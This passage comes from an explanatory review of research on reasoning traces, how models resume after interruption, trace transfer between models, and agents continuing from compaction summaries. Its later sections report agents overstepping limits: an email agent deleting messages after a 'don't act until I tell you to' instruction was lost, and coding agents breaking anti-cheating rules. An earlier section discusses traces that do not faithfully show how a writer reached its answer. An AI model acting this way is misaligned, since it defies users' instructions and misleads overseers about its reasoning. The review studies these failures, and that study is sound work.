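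A transcript from such a model has a gap where the reasoning was, but the model may still be able to fill it. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) points out that in Coconut and a related method, CODI, each vector follows deterministically from the input before it. Anyone who has the prompt and knows how many vectors the model produced can rerun the model and get the same vectors, apart from rounding. The text no longer carries the state between steps in these models, but the model can still rebuild that state from the text.

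That stops being true if the method adds random noise to the vectors. The transcript shows which word a model picked at random, but it doesn't show the noise added to a vector, so resuming from the same point would require the saved vectors or the random seed.

### Why people lose more

People use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, as Levy and colleagues note, while a model's tokens are the only thing that carries its state between passes. This is why an interruption sets a person back so much more than a model. The editor's reason for moving the paragraph was in her head, and it faded during the phone call. Even if her note and the chapter were unchanged, she came back to them in a slightly different state of mind.

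A model's weights don't change while it is idle, and no competing goals build up unless someone adds them to the text. The nearest thing to a resumption lag is the time the computer takes to process the text again, which depends on the length of the text and not on how long ago the model wrote it.

People and models also recover their state differently. A model repeats the computation that produced its activations, whereas the programmer who found a disabled line of code had to guess why she had disabled it. To repeat her own thinking, she would have to become the person she was the day before and reread everything in the same order.

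When people resume a task, they lose time and make errors largely because their notes never contained some of their mental state. These difficulties therefore don't show that a model's full text is insufficient for the model that wrote it. Even a complete transcript of a person's remarks might not restore her state, since she would read it with a changed memory. The model's advantage depends on having both the same weights and the full text. Another model has different weights, and a summary omits some of the text.

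### Stopping a model midway

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through mathematics and programming problems. They first let a model finish its chain-of-thought, then cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length. They gave the model the question, the shortened chain-of-thought and an added interruption, and recorded what it did next.

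Wu and colleagues interrupted the models by ending the reasoning and requiring an answer, asking the model to hurry, or changing the problem. The main tests used three models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Most commercial services don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning, so the researchers could not test closed models in the same way.

When models had to answer immediately, accuracy generally rose with the share of the trace they had already written. This suggests that partial traces contain useful progress, but cutting a trace early doesn't measure that progress cleanly, because models often kept reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. On hard problems, answers after an early cut were up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some models kept reasoning in code comments.

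Further reasoning can improve on a model's first answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was asked how old Caroline is if she is "three times older" than Ben, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Chris is 4. Told to answer at once, the model gave 12. It then wrote out the steps anyway and arrived at 24.

Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call *panic*. It lowered accuracy by up to 30%. On problems from a difficult American competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs interrupted 30% of the way through, but in only 4.6% of runs interrupted 90% of the way through. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to panic, though they report its share as up to 80% in one place and as over 90% of new errors in another.

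In one of these runs, the model's trace already contained the information it needed. The problem involved a lottery with 210 equally likely draws, and the model had worked out that 115 of them win a prize. Exactly one wins the grand prize, so a prizewinner has a 1 in 115 chance of having won it. In its hurried answer, the model repeated the 115 correctly but gave the chance as 1 in 105.

The largest losses came when the problem changed. Wu and colleagues started each model on an altered version of a problem and then sent a correction that restored the original. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. About 80% of these errors involved what they call *self-doubt*, in which the model treats the correction as doubtful and goes back to the old version. In one example, the problem first allowed scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the range to 1 to *y*. The model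 kept returning to the original wording, even though it had been instructed to expect updates.

These failures don't show that the traces had lost any of the models' state. Wu and colleagues never cut a trace and let the model continue without adding text. If they had, then by Levy and colleagues' argument the model's probabilities would have been the same as without the cut, apart from rounding. Each interruption added new text, and a model that had never stopped would have made the same mistakes if given the same words at the same point. A trace that leads to these mistakes can therefore still be a sufficient note.

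A late correction may be harder to use because more of the text depends on the old figures. An editor who forgot the old plan would avoid this problem, but a model rereads all its outdated steps. Even so, on the harder mathematics and programming problems, continuing from the old trace usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again.

Wu and colleagues reduced the self-doubt without changing the trace. After the correction, they added a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had verified the update and needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems. It helped less on the competition problems and programming tasks, and Qwen3 in particular still struggled with corrections to programming tasks.

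## What another model can recover from a reasoning trace

When a model rereads its own trace, its weights turn the same words into the same activations. A second model has different weights, so it can use only what the words mean to it. Giving it the trace therefore tests how much of the writer's state lies in meanings that both models share, such as ordinary English and the rules of algebra. If the trace were in a private code, such as a list of Catalan numbers with 10 added to each, the writer could continue from it but the second model could not.

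### An equally able stranger

The ideal experiment would use two separately trained models that are equally good at a task. The experimenter would stop one of them, the writer, partway through a problem and let each model continue many times from the same text *m*. If both models continue in the same ways at the same rates, *m* is a sufficient note for the other model as well as for the writer.

The model that reads a reasoning trace needs to be as capable as the model that wrote it. A weaker reader might fail to follow a clear step, and a stronger one might ignore the trace and solve the problem itself. The two models also need separate training, because closely related models could share a private code. Each model should also try the problem without the trace, to show how much the trace contributed.

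Dalton (2026) came fairly close to this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton swapped traces among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, saved after successive stages of training, and tested them on adding numbers of up to six digits. All three versions were about equally accurate when given the same trace, and all three did better with traces from the final version than with traces from the earlier two. But versions of one model would probably share any private shorthand, and the traces were complete and may well have contained the sum.

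Most other researchers have given a stronger model's trace to a weaker one and counted correct answers.

### Copying the answer or finishing the work

Cheng and colleagues used three providers and four weaker receivers, all with public weights, on three kinds of problem. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives in each one and what they own.

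| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' accuracy alone | 70.0–84.4% | 75.6–83.2% | 79.6–96.0% |
| Receivers' accuracy alone | 15.6–45.6% | 40.7–63.4% | 8.1–61.9% |
| Average gap to the provider, with its full trace | 0.17 points | 0.46 points | 3.63 points |

With the full trace, the receivers almost matched the providers. This is weak evidence of a good handover, because a full trace usually includes the answer, and a model needs little understanding to copy a number.

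Cheng and colleagues therefore cut each trace into ten parts of similar length. They gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on, and had them either answer at once or reason further first. They also found the earliest part of each trace that stated the correct answer, which they call the point of *answer leakage*. In cases where the provider was right and the receiver eventually was too, they compared this point with the first cut at which the receiver answered correctly.

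When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the leakage point. The receivers' accuracies also rose almost together as the traces grew longer, although the best receiver solves about three times as many AIME problems alone as the worst. Copying explains both results, whereas if the receivers had been working out the missing steps, the ones better at math should have pulled ahead.

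When the receivers could keep reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the leakage point. The trace had not yet stated those answers, so the receivers must have reached them through further reasoning. The true share is probably higher, because Cheng and colleagues counted an AIME answer as leaked whenever the right number appeared by itself, even as an intermediate result that happened to have the same value.

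Still, the 88.1% does not show how much the partial traces helped, because it may include problems that a receiver could solve without a trace. Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 AIME cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial one that did not yet state the answer. Using another model as a judge, they classified 235 of these partial traces as mainly supplying an approach, 234 as supplying intermediate results, and 25 as mixed or unclear. They checked 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 42.

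In one problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the pile sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The partial trace gave only an approach, the rule that the player to move loses with *n* tokens if *n* − 1 and *n* − 4 are both winning positions. From that rule, a receiver can work out that the losing sizes are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5 (2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on). There are 404 with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, so the answer is 809.

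Another partial trace supplied an intermediate result. For three non-negative whole numbers that add up to 300, it had reached

$$100(ab + bc + ca) - abc = 2{,}000{,}000.$$

A receiver that notices this is equivalent to (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0 has almost finished, because at least one of the numbers must be 100.

Some of the 494 successes may have been luck, because each longer trace gave the receiver a new attempt. Cheng and colleagues ran each attempt five times and took the most common answer. Suppose a receiver has a 40% chance of solving a certain problem on each run, however much of the trace it reads. It will get at least three of the five answers right on about 32% of attempts. If it fails without a trace, it then has about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once over the next five attempts. Such luck doesn't explain why average accuracy generally rose as the traces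 grew.

Copying mattered less for the other two kinds of problem. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before leakage, even when receivers had to answer immediately. The receivers' own knowledge probably accounts for much of this, since their accuracy differed before they had read any of the trace. A ZebraLogic answer has many parts, and a trace may state some long before the others. When receivers had to answer immediately, the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the parts by their first correct answer. When they could reason further before answering, the average was only 37.7%, and they could fill in the other parts from the clues.

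### Taking the answer out

Another way to deal with leakage is to delete the answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a separate model to remove explicit statements of the answer from each trace before giving it to five reasoning models. On a set of medical calculations, models gave the same answer 25% of the time without a shared trace and up to 66% of the time with one.

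The models often agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when it had to answer from the traces of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The traces clearly influenced it, since its accuracy would not have fallen so far if it had relied on its own ability. But deleting the answer from a trace doesn't remove every clue to it. If the trace ends with "multiply 72 by 1.2", the reader only has to do that multiplication.

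Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the help a partial trace gives by what they call its *potential*, the probability that a model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there. They estimated this by running the model 128 times from the same point. For one competition problem, the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, a single line should raise the potential a great deal:

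$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2 + 3n + 1)^2.$$

Any reader who knows some algebra can use the line "With *n* = 28, the answer is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869," whoever wrote it.

Other steps help only a particular model. On a problem about a walk to a coffee shop, the potential rose little while a small model did most of the difficult algebra. It rose much more when the model then substituted a number into an equation it already had, because it usually got that step wrong. Spelling out such a step would be of little use to another model that never has trouble with it.

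When Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of traces from larger models, its accuracy on AIME problems improved significantly. It improved both with traces from Qwen3-32B, which is in the same family, and with traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which writes quite differently.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, got a much less encouraging result. They chose mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, then gave that model between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's trace. On the problems that all ten models found this hard, none solved more than 9.2%. The models solved between 20% and 35% of their own sets of hard problems. But on average 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer, and models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one.

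The choice of problems may explain some of the difference. Bachmann and colleagues averaged results over a whole competition, including problems nearly within the small model's reach, while Li and Goyal kept only problems well beyond it. This could matter because a hint about factoring, for example, is useful to a solver who can do the rest of the algebra.

Li and Goyal also tested whether models could ignore useless text. They took problems that all 15 of their models could reliably solve and inserted the beginning of a model's reasoning about a different question into the trace. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered and solved the original problem only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, which was far worse at mathematics, did so 98.4% of the time. So two models with the same score on ordinary problems may differ greatly in how they handle text someone else wrote,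 which makes an "equally able stranger" hard to find.

### The same answer with different doubts

Counting correct answers can also hide a difference between reader and writer. Suppose a writer halfway through a question gives 70% to "yes", 20% to "unclear" and 10% to "no", while a reader of the same trace gives 70% to "yes", 5% to "unclear" and 25% to "no". Both rank "yes" first, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is about 0.19 rather than zero. If new information then rules out "yes", the writer will probably choose "unclear" and the reader "no".

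Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at these less likely answers in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They swapped traces among seven reasoning models on questions that divide people, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, so the researchers could compare the probability a model gave each answer with the proportion of people who chose it.

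On one set of questions, the source of the trace accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy between pairings of writer and reader. However, the reader accounted for 83.3% of the variation in how closely the probabilities given to all the possible answers matched people's answers. Readers took their most probable answer from the trace but divided the remaining probability mostly according to their own biases.

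The trace had little influence on the favourite answer until very late. The first half of the text accounted for only 4.3% of the variation in accuracy, while the first nine-tenths accounted for 65.2%. Chen and colleagues point out that traces often end with an explicit conclusion, so the late rise may again be due to answer leakage.

These results suggest that even a complete trace may not be a sufficient note for another model. They don't measure the shortfall directly, because they compare each reader with a group of people rather than with the model that wrote the trace. Two models can be equally far from what people think and still disagree with each other.

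### Whether models read their own family best

Models from one developer usually share much of their design and training data, so they might also reason in similar ways, making each other's traces easier to continue. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Reasoning Relay* that model family plays a decisive role. They had two stronger models, Gemma 4B and LLaMA 70B, write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then cut each solution at three points and had two smaller models, Gemma 1B and LLaMA 8B, finish it. They placed the cuts where the running sum of token log-probabilities reached 25%, 50% and 75% of the total, so passages where the writing model was less certain counted for more.

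| Writer (accuracy alone) | Reader (accuracy alone) | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B (68.06%) | Gemma 1B (36.28%) | 41.76% | 49.86% | 55.26% |
| Gemma 4B (68.06%) | LLaMA 8B (47.76%) | 43.60% | 53.24% | 63.80% |
| LLaMA 70B (60.80%) | Gemma 1B (36.28%) | 36.16% | 38.50% | 41.98% |
| LLaMA 70B (60.80%) | LLaMA 8B (47.76%) | 42.18% | 46.26% | 50.06% |

The table doesn't support such a strong claim. LLaMA 8B completed Gemma 4B's solutions more accurately than Gemma 1B did at every cutoff point. It also did better with Gemma 4B's solutions than with those of the larger LLaMA model. LLaMA 8B is simply better at math than Gemma 1B, and Gemma 4B wrote better solutions than the larger LLaMA model did.

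A fairer test is to compare how much more each reader gains from Gemma's text than from LLaMA's. The difference is 5.6 points for Gemma 1B and 1.4 for LLaMA 8B at the first cut, 11.4 and 7.0 at the second, and 13.3 and 13.7 at the third. So there may be a family advantage of about four points on this measure at the first two cuts, which is more than chance would usually produce with 5,000 problems, but it disappears at the third. Even the early advantage could have another cause, since Gemma 1B is the weaker reader and may benefit more from a better solution.

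In three of its six tests, LLaMA 8B did worse with a partial solution than it had done alone. For instance, its score fell from 47.76% to 42.18% when it was given the first quarter of LLaMA 70B's text. The way the partial solution was presented may have caused some of the drop, because Lu and colleagues put it in the user's message, after the question, so LLaMA 8B did not receive it as its own unfinished work. Having each model continue its own truncated solution in the same format would have shown how much this mattered.

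*CoT-X* (2025) reports a broader comparison, covering 64 pairings of eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing examinations. One model wrote a trace, Qwen3-32B shortened it, and another model answered from the shortened version. Transfer was more reliable within a family but still worked between families.

Ability is a confound here too. Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1-7B when each answered from its own reasoning. Transfer also worked better from DeepSeek models to Qwen models than in the other direction, as one would expect if the Qwen models were better at answering the questions regardless of the trace. And because a Qwen model rewrote every trace, the Qwen readers always received text from their own model family.

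The benefit of shortening is also hard to separate from answer leakage. With a limit of 64 tokens, readers averaged 52% with the shortened traces and 37% with the first 64 tokens of the originals. The shortening method favours passages near the conclusion, and at this length it keeps little besides the conclusion and the main evidence. The opening of a long trace rarely contains the answer, so readers of the shortened traces may have done better only because they could copy the answer.

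Bachmann and colleagues also found that Qwen3-0.6B gained more from the traces of a model in its own family than from those of GPT-OSS-20B. Because this comparison tests only one model on traces from two others, the larger gain could be due to the shared family or to better traces.

### Why a useful trace may not describe its writer

A successful transfer shows that a trace contains something useful that another model can read. If the trace does not yet state the answer and the reader could not have solved the problem alone, the reader must have used partial work from the trace, such as the rule for the token game. The transfer would have failed if the trace were written in a private code that the reader did not share.

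A reader's success with a trace doesn't show that the writer used the work in it to reach its own answer. The reader's score depends only on the trace, the question and the reader. If two writers produced the same trace, one by reasoning through each step and the other by remembering the answer and composing a derivation to fit, every reader would do equally well with both. Cheng and colleagues themselves warn that transfer is not evidence that a trace describes its writer faithfully.

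The trace with the false hint about the triangle would transfer perfectly, even though it conceals where its answer came from. A correct answer may also have little connection with the reasoning before it. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long passage that brought it no closer to a solution, then gave the correct answer, 80, along with a note that its reasoning did not support it. A reader could still copy that answer from the end of the trace.

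A trace can help an observer predict the writer's answers without showing how the writer decided. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well a judge model could predict other models' answers with and without a trace. A trace from a Llama model improved the judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Those models had not written the trace, so it could not have described how they decided and must have helped mainly by giving the judge information about the question. The remaining 5.8 points suggest that the trace also carried something specific to its writer, but this could be a characteristic mistake or simply the answer the writer was about to give.

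A failed transfer is also weak evidence about whether a trace reflects the writer's reasoning. LLaMA 8B did worse when given the opening of LLaMA 70B's solutions, but this doesn't mean that the solutions misrepresented the larger model's reasoning. The smaller model may have been unable to follow the argument, or the unfamiliar format may have hurt its performance.

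## What is lost when an agent continues from a summary

A model can lose track of even its own work if it has to continue from a text that omits most of what it did. This happens routinely to *agents*, which are models that work in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. A program called the *scaffold* carries it out and adds the result to the context before the model chooses its next action. After a few hundred actions, the context may be full.

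### How compaction works

*Compaction* makes room by replacing most of the history with a short summary. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The scaffold keeps track of how much room remains. In one of their set-ups, the limit is 64,000 tokens and compaction begins when fewer than 10,240 are left.
2. The scaffold adds an instruction to the end of the history. It asks for whatever the model will need in order to go on, including the goal, the completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps.
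3. The model writes the summary while it can still read the whole history.
4. The scaffold discards the old context and starts a new one. If *p* is the system's standing instructions, *m* the summary and $z_i$ the *i*-th action with its result, the new context after *t* actions is $p \oplus m \oplus (z_{t-1}, z_t)$.
5. The model carries on from there until the context fills up again. The next summary is then partly a summary of this one.

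The user's original request doesn't appear in that formula, so it is kept only if the summary repeats it. Other scaffolds copy the request into the new context word for word, which preserves any rules it contains.

Continuing from a summary is more like a person returning to notes than any other way a model can resume. Most of the text from which the model could have recomputed its state is gone, so it has only the summary and whatever its earlier work left in its environment, like the programmer who comes in the next morning to a one-line note about a retry setting.

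A person's notes can jog her memory, but a summary can't remind the model of anything, because its weights hold no trace of the run. But when the model writes the summary, it still has the full history, with nothing faded, and can check every detail against it.

How well an agent continues from a summary varies with the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues gave one agent 200 programming tasks and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with a second model's and 49.0% with a third's. With only 200 tasks, these differences could be partly due to chance.

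### Two hundred interrupted tasks

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on tasks that an agent could reliably do. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept 200 tasks that it solved every time: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 pieces of office work. In one search task, the agent had to find the name of a yacht whose black pennant a seabird attacked on the morning of 18 February 2014.

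The experiment used one successful run of each task, cut a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve recent models each summarized the history before the cut in about 10% of its original length. An agent then received the original request, the summary and the files as they stood at the cut, and tried to finish the task in no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point. The same agent handled every task of a given kind, so only the summaries differed.

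On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). Cutting later had opposite effects on the two main kinds of task. The success rate on searches fell from 52.9% at the first cut to 42.6% at the second and 34.6% at the third, while the rate on software repairs rose from 64.0% to 72.7% and then 86.1%. The agent did best on office work after the second cut, but with only eight or nine tasks at each cut, the difference may be due to chance.

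The software histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the first cut, so limiting the summary to a tenth of the original length left only about 230 tokens. In ordinary use, a scaffold would not compact so short a history.

### How much of the shortfall is loss

The agent had solved all 200 tasks before, so 56.7% looks like a loss of 43 points. But an agent that has solved a task three times may still fail on the fourth attempt. Suppose its chance of solving a task, *q*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For tasks that it has solved three times running, its average chance of solving them again is

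$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^4\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^3\,dq} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = 0.8,$$

so it would fail on a fifth of them even with its history intact. The true share is probably smaller, because real agents solve many tasks nearly every time.

The limit on actions makes this worse. More than nine in ten failures came from running out of actions, but even a second run with the full history would sometimes take longer than the first, and the test would count that as a failure.

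Chen and colleagues did not test the agent with its full history under the same limit, which could have separated the two effects. They report averaging the results of three attempts from each summary, which should even out some of the luck. But for eleven of the twelve summarizing models, every published score comes to a whole number of tasks. An average of three attempts would seldom do that, so it's unclear how much luck the averaging removed.

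The comparison between summarizers is more reliable, because all of them had the same tasks, cuts and limits. The best and worst differed by 22.5 points, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared runs that used summaries with runs that kept the full history. Two models each made three attempts at errands in simulated apps (AppWorld) and at office tasks (OfficeBench). When summaries replaced the full history, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 84.1% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 82.1% to 78.9% on OfficeBench. MiniMax-M3's fell from 85.3% to 74.8% on AppWorld but rose from 82.1% to 84.2% on OfficeBench.

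These losses may be so much smaller than 43 points partly because the agents could take extra steps to recover what they had lost. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 18.6 steps per AppWorld task with summaries and 12.1 with the full history. Many of the slower runs would have failed under CompAct-Bench's rules. Luck also plays a large part, even without compaction. With its full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 85.3% of the AppWorld tasks on average, but only 73.8% in all three attempts.

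Summaries can even help. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries raised scores in competition mathematics and web search. On one set of olympiad problems, a small Qwen model scored 38.9% without summaries and 41.4% with a summary every 16,000 tokens. It scored 45.5% when it checked before each summary whether it had finished a sub-problem, and put off the summary if it was in the middle of a derivation. The runs with summaries used almost three times as many tokens as those without, so longer thinking may explain part of the gain.

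When summaries were made at regular intervals, the same model's answer changed from wrong to right after a summary 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. A summary that leaves out a false start can improve the answer, but it isn't a sufficient note, because the model would have continued differently if it could still see the false start.

### What the files hold

Chen and colleagues also ran the agent without any summary to see how much it could recover from its environment. In a software task, the agent's changes stay in the files, whereas what it learns in a web search exists only in the conversation.

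| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: request only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: request and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Software: request and original files | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Software: request and changed files | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software: request, changed files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the last cut, the changed files alone raised success on software tasks by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. At the first cut, the summary made no meaningful difference (2.7 points, or less than one task out of 33). The agent had changed at least one file in 88% of the tasks by the last cut, compared with 30% by the first. Many of these repairs were nearly finished, and 41% of the successful runs from the last cut took at most two more actions. The summary may have helped there mainly by indicating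 that a repair was complete and ready to submit.

In the search results, a summary raised the agent's success rate by 26 or 27 points at every cut. Success with a summary fell as the history grew, but success without one fell just as far, so the drop doesn't show that the summaries got worse. The later summaries did have more to make up for. A summary that kept everything would have helped more at the last cut, when the agent had the most findings to lose and the fewest actions left to find them again.

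Saved files may also explain why compaction hardly affects some agents' performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied runs lasting hours, in which agents replicated machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilt a program from its behaviour (ProgramBench) or trained a small model (PostTrainBench). The researchers set the scaffold to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. Both models have context limits of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose limit is 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

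Salle and colleagues argue that such tests are an easy case for compaction because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its own files. Their samples were small (three papers and two programs, each run twice per setting), so they could have missed moderate effects.

Having the information on disk isn't always enough. In another condition, the scaffold saved the complete history to a file, and the summary included the file's location. This did not improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Agents may fail to check the file because they don't know that anything is missing.

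The researchers also deleted older reasoning text from the history before the model summarized it, leaving the actions and their results. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. This suggests that GPT-5.4's chain-of-thought held useful information missing from the rest of the history, though the 16-point drop is a rough estimate because there were so few runs. GPT-5.4's score also fell to 0.43 when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries with all the reasoning available.

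### Rules that drop out

An agent continuing from a summary can tell from its half-written code what it is building, but not what its user has forbidden. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules were in the first message, which compaction removed. The instructions for summarizing said to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

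The model writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous one, so once a rule is left out, later summaries can't recover it. But the averages also combine models that omit rules at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The two GPT models generally compacted more often, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries, which alone would raise the average for those summaries.

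Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They used a model to pick out 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of these were still in the next summary. The summaries left out only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch.

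Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses with a test suite called CONPACT, which Salle and colleagues cite as COMPINT. They inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and only 17% survived on average. The test's design probably explains part of the difference. To make the chat histories long enough, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations, and they put the constraint in the first message, where a summarizer could reasonably treat it as no longer relevant. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that software projects had stated in their own issue reports.

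Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does when a summary omits a constraint. The agent, based on the model gpt-oss-120b, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8%).

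When the message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One possible reason is that the summaries had changed the description of the task as well as leaving out a sentence. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and repeating the instruction would not correct that.

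An agent doesn't always break a rule that it has lost. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke each rule between one compaction and the next. They broke it in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary had left it out and in 0.3% when the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), but this difference is also inconclusive. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it had broken a rule before the first compaction.

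A summary that omits a rule works only until the rule matters. Half of the constraints lost in the real sessions never came up again, so those cases don't show that an agent can do without them.

### Alternating between unfinished tasks

Users can also give an agent other work in the same conversation before it has finished the first task. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 tasks from 19 software projects. Each task had two versions, one with its requests in a row and one with requests for four other tasks from the same project in between. Each task had its own copy of the files, so the agent could not overwrite its unfinished work. Switching lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 11.5 percentage points, with drops of 6.0 to 15.0 points for individual agents.

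The files were intact, so the agents must have lost track of something in the conversation. Compaction explains only part of the loss, because the other tasks also filled the context with unrelated requests and results. Mixing up similar tasks doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since the gap averaged 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same folders and 14.9 when they involved a different part of the project. However, the two groups contained different tasks.

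Chang and colleagues then gave two of the models something close to a set of notes. An add-on selected the history relevant to the current task and kept a short record of each task's goal, constraints, progress and pending work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's completion rate after switching rose from 31.5% to 42.5% with the selected history alone and to 47.0% with the records as well, compared with 46.0% without switching. GLM-5.3's rate rose from 43.0% to 46.5% with the history and to 48.5% with both, compared with 49.5% without switching. The add-on also kept the user's requests and the latest exchanges word for word, so the records didn't have to contain everything.

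### Omission and distortion

A summary can leave something out (*omission*) or get it wrong (*distortion*). Chen and colleagues used a model to list what the agent would need each time it continued from a summary, about 28 items per task, and to compare every summary with the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

One of the software tasks shows how an omission can lead to failure. SymPy, a program for algebra, was losing a factor of (*x* − 1)(*y* − 1). The agent had traced the fault to a routine that removes repeated factors by dividing a polynomial by whatever it has in common with its derivative. For

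$$f = (x-1)(y-1), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = y-1,$$

the common part is *y* − 1, so the routine divides it out and leaves only *x* − 1, although neither factor repeats. The repair is to take the derivative with respect to *y* as well. That derivative is *x* − 1, which has nothing in common with *y* − 1, so the routine removes nothing.

Before the cut, the agent had found a SymPy function that differentiates with respect to any chosen variable, but had not changed any files. All twelve summaries described the fault correctly. Eight named the function, and the agent completed the repair from four of those. It failed with all four summaries that left the function out. After one of these, it spent the first five of its eight actions finding the routine and the function again, and ran out of actions before finishing. Twelve summaries are too few to rule out chance.

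Min and Chen describe an agent that followed a faulty paraphrase in its summary even though the user's own words were still in its context, so more searching would not have corrected the error. The user had asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as a yes or a no, so the agent needed to change one answer to no. The summary recorded the request as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. It failed in two of three runs, but succeeded in all three when Min and Chen removed that decision from the summary.

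A summary can also preserve a fact but present it as more or less settled than it was. In one CompAct-Bench search, the agent had set aside an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch, but eight still treated the article as a possible match. The agent continued from each of these eight and, in five cases, used all 39 remaining actions without finding an answer. It found the right answer from each of the four summaries that did not treat the article as a possible match. Counting preserved facts would have given the twelve summaries similar scores.

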